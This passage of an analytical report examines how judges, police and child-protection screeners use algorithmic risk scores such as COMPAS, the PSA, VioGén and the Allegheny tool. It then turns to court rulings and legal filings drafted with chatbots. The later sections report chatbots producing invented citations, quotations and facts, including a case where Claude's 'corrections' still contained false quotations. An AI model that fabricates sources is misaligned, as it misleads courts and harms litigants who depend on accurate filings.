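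The scores predict moderately well. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A well-informed judge therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score.

### The Loomis ruling

Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report to the sentencing judge included high-risk COMPAS scores for Loomis, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose method was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions for using COMPAS.

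A judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the score must warn that the seller keeps the method secret, that the score describes groups rather than the individual, and that the developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing. It must also warn that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as too risky, and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.

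These conditions are hard to enforce. A judge who relied heavily on a score could easily find other reasons to write down, since most offenders have a record or a serious charge. The court also allowed judges to use the score when considering whether a low-risk offender could safely avoid prison, which is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison someone. The warnings are general, and may not help a judge who can't check the score any more than the word "Verify" helped Skitka's students.

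### Two meanings of a fair score

In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. These claims can both be true. In the hypothetical example below, 60% of people rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend in both groups.

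| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Rated high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated high risk among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Rated low risk among those who reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the worse rating as such a person in group B. A court could bring the error rates closer together by using a different cut-off for each group, but "high risk" would then mean something different in each. Except in unusual cases, such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate, no score can have both the same meaning and the same error rates in each group.

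The choice between them is a moral one, and the data make it harder. Researchers usually count rearrests or convictions because they can't count crimes that nobody reports. If police watch one group more closely, its members will appear to reoffend more often than they do. A score can then predict arrests equally well for both groups while exaggerating the danger from the group that is watched more closely.

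### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. A single judge decided every case, with the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in some and without it in others.

The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, a net change of about one decision in 18, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

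To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers had to consider two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. They could observe only the first. But because the cases were randomised, the share of people who would cause no trouble if released should be the same whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. If the judge released fewer of these people in one group of cases, the judge must have set unnecessary bail for more of them. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in unnecessary bail between the groups without knowing the total. Neither kind of error changed significantly when the judge saw the recommendation.

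The trial had no cases in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on how it would have performed. Following the PSA every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, with no clear reduction in new crimes. They found the same for recommendations that Llama 3, a general language model, generated from the same facts.

Whether the judge was better than the PSA depends partly on how one weighs the errors. The data clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary order for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and many people would consider the new crime worse. The PSA's harshness may come from the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations rather than from poor predictions. A more lenient formula might have done better with the same scores.

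Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise another difficulty. The judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases, and people like to decide consistently. A judge who has to decide half the cases without the PSA may largely ignore it in the other half, in which case the trial would understate how much the PSA would influence decisions if it were used in every case. The analysis also used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled. The trial is good evidence that showing this judge the PSA made little difference, but one judge can't represent the profession.

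### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

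A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new crimes simply because more defendants are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of people. Because cases reached judges almost at random, they could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. More lenient judges released some of the kinds of people whom stricter judges jailed, and the researchers extrapolated from how those people behaved.

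Overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Only about six of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm.

The two studies tested different things, so this finding need not contradict the one from Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county issued them, so an overly strict formula counted against the PSA. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their comparison measured only skill at telling defendants apart by risk. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than most judges and still recommend bail for too many of them. Dane County's judge may also have been unusually skilled.

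The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and in cases that looked similar. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct.

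A cap on overrides would therefore restrain both groups equally. A court could instead measure how each judge's overrides turn out and give more freedom to those who do well. But the finding that the algorithm outperforms most judges depends on a statistical estimate of what jailed people would have done if released. A small court would also have too few cases to rate each judge fairly.

Judges' inconsistency seems to be a large part of the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study of bail decisions in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their lapses. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that an algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by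 up to 41.9%. But those figures assume that courts follow the algorithm, and judges in Kentucky often did not.

### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976. In June 2011 its legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but just before the law judges were releasing only 32% of them without money bail. Judges could still require money bail, but they had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*.

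The state calculated the scores the same way before and after the law, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions to set no money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it and found an increase of around 40%.

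Some of that increase could have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation did not. The pattern there suggested that they had done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the high-risk line to the recommendation itself.

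The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so Albright suggests that the recommendation gave them some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, people may blame the judge, but a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. Nobody can see the opposite mistake, because a person who stays in jail cannot show that release would have been safe. The explanation is plausible, but Albright inferred it from the pattern of decisions.

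Other evidence suggests that judges respond to public pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The effect on Kentucky's jails was much smaller than the effect on bail. The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. Releases probably changed less than bail because many people who receive money bail manage to pay it. By early 2016 more than half of the initial gain in releases had disappeared,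 according to The Intercept (2020).

Judges did not apply the recommendation evenly. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. An earlier version of Albright's paper found that the policy widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score, and linked this to differences in how closely judges followed the recommendations. Part of the gap could arise without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently, if Black defendants more often came before judges who ignored the policy. But the 2019 finding suggests this does not fully explain the gap.

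### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for sentencing and recommending that low-risk offenders convicted of nonviolent crimes avoid prison or jail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change and found that judges gave somewhat longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. This did not reduce reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports little or no effect on incarceration rates in Virginia or Kentucky.

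Age explains much of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so their age raised their risk scores, but judges continued to treat them leniently. These overrides were not all errors, because courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for what they do, and a sentence is meant to reflect blame as well as risk. If the public agrees with that principle, judges had good reason to reject the tool's recommendation.

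Overrides that follow race have no such defence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in Stevenson and Doleac's data, being Black was associated with longer sentences than the tool's recommendation would suggest, while age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but in the courts that appeared to use it most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for others. The tool may have contributed to that rise through its scores as well as through the exceptions judges made.

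Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert low-risk offenders. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that the people judges locked up would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real dangers that the score left out, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

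### The officer behind the score

Pretrial officers, as well as judges, can change the effect of a score. They collect the information for it, often by interviewing defendants in jail, and report the result to the court. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed the work in eight places.

Officers using Virginia's pretrial tool had considerable discretion, even though its questions were fixed. The questions include whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer admitted changing the answers on employment and drug history when a defendant was near a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes leaving the new answers in place.

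Some defendants never received a score because jail staff reported, perhaps falsely, that they had refused an interview. Judges could then hold the missing score against them.

Virginia's officers can also override the recommendation openly if they write a justification. State guidelines limit such overrides to 15% of recommendations, but officers can avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding a note about the defendant's circumstances. Some officers recommended jail for homeless heroin users because they feared the users would die outside. Others were protecting themselves, including one who opposed release in rape cases so that nobody could blame pretrial services for a later crime, saying, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

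This is a poor way to combine two human checks. The officer recommends jail expecting the judge to correct any excess, but a judge worried about blame may be reluctant to release someone the officer wanted to hold. The judge may also attribute the result to the computer when an officer has already adjusted it. Kentucky reduced this problem by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres without an interview, though its officers can still influence judges through written reports about defendants.

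Riley chose the first set of interviewees mainly from places that had won grants to reduce jailing, and interviewees may not admit everything they do. The interviews show how officers alter scores and recommendations, but not how often. They are still a reason for caution about studies that assume the algorithm alone determines the recommendation, at least for tools that depend on interviewing the defendant.

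### Do judges defer to machines?

Critics often worry that judges will treat risk scores as scientific and stop thinking for themselves. Experiments with members of the public offer some support for a weaker version of this worry. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which participants who saw algorithmic advice predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also had different effects for Black and white defendants rated high risk.

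A later experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2021, found that participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, relative to the harm of jail, when deciding whether to release a defendant. A judge could be influenced in the same way and still disagree with the score in many cases, so an override rate would not reveal the change in the judge's priorities.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 members of the American public make parole decisions alone, with simulated AI advice, and with the same kind of advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The advice was right exactly half the time, so a participant who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50% of cases. Participants agreed with it in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that chance could explain. People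 would reach 59% if they adopted the advice automatically in about 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest. Participants' accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the whole improvement could be due to participants making more decisions in some conditions than in others. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and charts. Participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions, and chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation and judged that the unequal numbers did not matter, but someone with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

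Evidence from real courts gives little support to the fear that judges generally defer to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to the high override rates, the null result in Dane County and the declining influence of scores in Virginia. They conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias, but they note that most of the good studies cover a few tools in the United States.

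Their conclusion is reasonable as a claim about deference in general, but override rates are a weak test of automation bias. A judge could reject 30% of recommendations and still follow many of the wrong ones. A direct test would compare the judge's decisions with and without the recommendations, as Rosbach's study did with pathologists. The Dane County study comes closest, and its results rule out a large overall effect of the PSA on one judge's errors. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues examined the overrides, they found no clear sign that the judge was rejecting the PSA's mistaken recommendations rather than its sound ones.

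Reviews of older studies are also inconclusive. One review combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that would lower the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the better evidence from Kentucky and Virginia suggests much smaller effects.

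The evidence for selective override is stronger. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges' departures from recommendations differed by race, and most judges in the city Angelova studied overrode the algorithm without improving on it. A court with a low override rate could have the same problem if its few exceptions mostly went against one group. The court could check by comparing the exceptions judges make for people with the same score and similar charges. Kentucky required judges to give reasons for their exceptions, but according to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how they used the scores.

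## Risk scores used by police and child-protection workers

Police officers and child-protection workers use risk scores mainly to decide whom to protect, while judges use them to decide whom to jail. A wrong score may leave a woman without a patrol outside her home, or send an investigator to an innocent family. Police in Spain seldom change the risk rating that the VioGén system gives a victim of domestic violence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who screen calls about child neglect often departed from the score they were shown, especially when a fault had made it wrong.

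### How VioGén rates a victim

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere in the country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators. The ministry's manual for police, *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), lists them in five groups: the history of violence, the man's behaviour and background, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances. For example, the officer records whether the man used a weapon, whether the woman has recently told him she wants to leave, and whether she thinks he could kill her.

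The software gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a level of risk. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A total of up to 9.4 points out of a possible 77 meant negligible risk, and a total above 45.3 meant extreme risk. The designers set the cut-offs partly so that police would have enough resources to protect the women at each level, so a woman's rating depended on police resources as well as on the danger she faced.

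The table shows the five levels that police used until 2025, with the share of active cases at each level in 2021.

| Level | Share of active cases | Police review the risk within |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.30% | 3 months |
| Low | 41.82% | 60 days |
| Medium | 12.02% | 30 days |
| High | 0.83% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |

Women at the lower risk levels mainly got follow-up calls. At higher levels, police sent patrols and tracked the man's movements. At the extreme level, police guarded the woman around the clock.

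Officers may raise the risk rating if they know of a danger the form does not capture, but they cannot lower it. They leave the rating unchanged in about 95% of cases. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both took this figure from a 2014 study, and officials were still giving it in 2024. Eticas infers that officers treat the rating as more than a recommendation. That may be true, but the 95% also includes every case in which an officer thought the rating too high and could not lower it.

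### Deaths among women with low ratings

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the VioGén algorithm rated her at low risk and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said no officer had interviewed them.

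The rating can also influence people outside the police. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her risk rating of "negligible" and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

The investigation found the risk ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of the women (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. That percentage doesn't show what share of all women with such ratings were in serious danger. The ministry counts 247 killings among 814,000 women since 2007. If 56% of those 247 women had low or negligible ratings, and 83% of all the women did (the share among active cases in 2024), then partners or former partners killed about one in 4,900 of the women with such ratings.

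Judging from the deaths how well VioGén separates women by risk also requires knowing how many women had each rating. A useless score would have put about 83% of the killed women at the two lowest levels, because about 83% of active cases were rated there. Women at medium risk or above made up 17% of active cases but 44% of the deaths in the sample, so their death rate was roughly four times as high. The difference in danger may have been larger, because these women also received more protection. If that protection had saved all of them, every death would have been among women with lower ratings, however good the score.

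Repeat attacks are a better test because they are far more common and are what the main score is meant to predict. The ministry says that about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm, and that repeat attacks occur in about 15% of all cases. If these figures cover the same women, and the 2021 shares in the table apply, about 43% of women at the higher levels would have suffered another attack. That would suggest the score does sort women by risk. Even so, a low rating would be poor grounds for telling a woman she is safe, because about one in seven women rated low risk reported further harm.

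The ministry replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. These objections are fair, but outsiders can't check how many deaths they explain, because the ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women. The ministry also said it was an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had reduced violence, since repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to 15%. The fall is encouraging, but Spain was also carrying out a wide-ranging 2004 law on violence against women, and the count leaves out attacks that women did not report.

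The ministry is right that homicide is difficult to predict. In 2019 it added a separate scale that moves some women to a higher level if they seem at risk of being killed. Eticas gives the scale's specificity as 0.60 and its sensitivity as .084, presumably a misprint for 0.84, since the printed figure would make the scale worse than guessing. At the ministry's rate, about 30 of every 100,000 women would be killed. A scale with 84% sensitivity and 60% specificity would flag about 25 of them, along with about 40,000 women who would not be killed.

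### The 2025 protocol

VioGén-2 came into use in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). New rules followed at the end of June 2025. In *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), Spain's Ministry of the Interior abolished the "negligible" risk level and moved the women in it to the "low" level. The ministry acknowledged that the old name was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks some of these women later suffered.

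The change may be smaller than it sounds. Police already reviewed the risk of women at the negligible level every three months, according to Spain's Ministry of Equality. The new rules require them to review a low-risk case within 90 days if no court order is in force. The new name could still help if it makes judges less likely to treat the rating as proof that a woman is safe.

Other rules address the quality of the answers. Officers must try to check a woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and have up to 72 hours to revise the first assessment. They must also tell her her risk level and which indicators matter most. About a third of the 31 women Eticas interviewed had not known their level, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, such as having to answer it in a state of shock. Eticas found these women through a survivors' organisation,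 so they may not be typical, but their accounts suggest why extra time to revise the assessment could help.

Officers are still not allowed to lower a rating. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the system because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to judge the system by. If the new low level contains about as many women as the two old levels combined, we would expect three of the four to have that rating even if the score were useless.

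### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County's child-protection hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate them all, and an investigation burdens a family even when it finds nothing. A call screener decides which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family.

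Two models produce the score. One estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will call about the child again. The screener sees the highest result for any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but the screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

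After the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families. Screeners had therefore seen incorrect scores, though the errors were usually small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores, because showing them wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. They examined decisions on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

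Screeners paid attention to the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label according to the model, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it. But they investigated only 66% of the cases that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They closed the other 43% of these wrongly labelled cases, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval.

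Screeners did better when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The visits supported these decisions, as caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores.

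Screeners may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. They may have judged each call and the family's records much as they had before, and reached the decision that a correct score would also have supported. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the model should have displayed. Their study is therefore good evidence that people can limit the damage from a computer fault, but weaker evidence that they can catch the model's own mistakes.

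### Racial disparities and other objections

The placement model predicts what the authorities will do to a family, not whether a child is in danger. If the authorities watch some groups of families more closely than others, the model can be wrong about whole groups, as scores based on arrests can be. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that makes this point about the Allegheny tool.

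The same paper summarises a 2022 study of the Allegheny tool by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues. They found that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased if it had acted alone, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. The tool never decided alone, so the study compares real decisions with hypothetical ones.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with another child-protection score, found that letting workers see the score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The two results are compatible, because workers may correct some of a tool's bias while the tool corrects some of theirs. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of Black children became slightly less common after the launch and those of white children slightly more common. A narrower gap does not by itself show that more decisions were right.

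Journalists and disability advocates have also criticised the tool, partly because its inputs include records of public benefits and behavioural health. A parent who seeks treatment through a public programme leaves a record, while one with the same condition who pays privately may not. If such records raise the score, the tool could penalise people for asking for help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no link between neighbourhood poverty and how often screeners investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label. This suggests that screeners treated those cases evenly, but not that the model scored rich and poor families fairly.

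As precautions, the county commissioned an ethical analysis before launching the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). A survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 American states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021.

### Why Pittsburgh's screeners departed from the score more often

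The override rates in Spain and Pittsburgh are not directly comparable. Spanish officers raised about 5% of all ratings, whereas Pittsburgh's screeners rejected 34% of the mandatory labels they saw, which apply only to the highest scores. The closest Pittsburgh equivalent to raising a rating is investigating a case despite a low score, which screeners did in about 30% of the cases with the *lowest* displayed scores. But a low score in Pittsburgh was not an instruction to close the case, while a VioGén level automatically determines a woman's protection. The gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

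The best-supported explanation is that Pittsburgh's screeners had access to other information. They had the call itself and could look up the family's records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. Their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one, as one would expect if they were using those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this directly because every screener had the same access.

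A Spanish officer also has evidence beyond the rating, but the rating is calculated from the officer's own answers. If a frightened woman leaves something out and the officer doesn't ask anyone else, both the form and the officer's judgement will miss it. An officer who recognises the danger may record it on the form, making the rating high enough that it needs no override. A low override rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officers are careless.

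Evidence on time pressure comes mainly from Spain. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied on VioGén more when the pandemic increased their workload. A police union says some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a rating adds to their workload because it commits the police to providing more protection. Pittsburgh's screeners also worked within limits, since the county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool's launch. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues believe the screeners had time to inspect the records.

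Learning the job without a score may matter too. Pittsburgh's screeners had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Few Spanish officers have probably worked much without VioGén, which was 17 years old in 2024. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create it, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its result. This fits the idea that familiarity increases reliance, but officers might also trust it because they have seen it work.

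Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation. As with Kentucky's judges, following the recommendation may protect an officer from blame, and Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for the decision. But raising the rating protects an officer even more if an attack follows, so this fear should make overrides more common. Perhaps officers worry more about having to justify the extra resources. Nobody has measured this in either place.

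The need for a supervisor's approval can't explain the difference either. Pittsburgh screeners needed it to close a mandatory case and still closed a third of those cases, while Spain's rules let officers raise a rating on their own judgement. The approval rule may have prevented some overrides in Pittsburgh, but the study can't show how many because it didn't compare these screeners with any who could close such cases alone.

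Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the computer's. Spain could add a question for this at the end of the form, before the rating appears. The answers would show how often officers disagree with VioGén in either direction, which the 5% figure does not measure. The ministry could then compare women who had received the same protection to find out whether the officers or the software had better predicted further attacks.

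## Court rulings drafted with generative AI

A risk score gives an official one number to weigh in a decision, whereas a chatbot can write the decision itself, with facts, quotations and citations that look like a judge's own work. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings containing false material after members of their staff had used chatbots.

### Two withdrawn rulings

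On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing CorMedix, a drug company, of lying about one of its products. A lawyer for the defendants then wrote to him about mistakes in his opinion, which gave the wrong outcomes or holdings for three earlier cases, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The opinion also attributed invented quotations to other courts and to the defendants (ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*).

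On 20 July, in a teachers' union's suit against state officials, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that takes effect before a full hearing. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) later listed the order's errors in a letter to the judge. The order named people who were not parties, misquoted the state law in dispute, made factual claims that the record did not support, and relied on declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

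Grassley asked both judges for an explanation. The table traces each draft through the checks it should have received, as Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) described them in letters that October.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the chatbot | An intern used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy | A law clerk used Perplexity to summarise the case file for a first draft |
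| Review by staff, including a citation check | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Publication | An early draft went out by mistake | An early draft went out by mistake |
| Discovery of the errors | Defendants' lawyer, after 22 days | Defendants' lawyers, within three days |
| New rules | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting, and more review | A second clerk checks every draft, and staff attach a printout of every cited case |

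The two letters describe the missed review in almost identical sentences, so they are not fully independent accounts. Neither judge explained how a draft he had not approved came to be issued in his name, or whether he had read it. Reading and approving the draft is the most important step, because the decision is the judge's.

Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain them, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). In his letter he said he had meant a failure to confirm facts, rather than an error in legal reasoning. That is hard to accept, because the order misquoted the law it was about. He also declined to put the flawed order back on the public docket because he feared someone might cite it, although a copy remains attached to a motion in the case.

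American judges relied on other people's drafts long before chatbots. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that most judges discuss a case with a law clerk and then ask the clerk for a first draft. She had never heard of a clerk making up a case or a quotation. A judge reviewing a clerk's draft would naturally look for weak arguments and assume the sources existed, but that assumption is unsafe with a chatbot's draft because chatbots can invent sources.

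The new rules address some of the errors better than others. Neals's intern had already ignored his spoken ban and the law school's policy, so a written ban may not stop the next intern. Wingate's second clerk may help, though in Skitka's experiment a second crew member did not reduce errors. Printing every case is a better safeguard because nobody can print a case that does not exist. But none of the errors Grassley listed in Wingate's order was an invented precedent. Catching those errors would have required comparing the draft with the statute and the case file.

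### False citations from lawyers

A judge can also sign false material that came from a lawyer. In many American state courts, the judge asks the winning side to draft the order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, the trial judge signed an order prepared by the husband's lawyer that relied on two cases that did not exist. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the husband's lawyer responded with a brief that cited more fictitious cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI, but she had not admitted it.

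In all three cases, the losing side found the errors. That was fortunate, because a person without a lawyer may not know how to look up a precedent, and people who lose small cases seldom appeal.

The best-known count of false AI material in court documents is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer. By mid-2026 it held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them American, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Members of the public contribute cases, so the total depends on who notices an error and reports it. The American share of 70% may partly reflect closer attention there. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. Most examples come from lawyers and people representing themselves, so the total is weak evidence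 about judges' own rulings.

In two incidents in 2026, lawyers who used AI did not properly check what they filed. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven false or distorted quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000. In a New York trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases cited, 14 did not exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client.

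In Mississippi, lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees filed invented citations. Two of the four lawyers had signed filings without reading them, and Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp" (Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026)). Courts usually count on each side to expose the other's mistakes. If neither side reads its own filings, the judge has to do more of the checking.

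### An AI arbitrator

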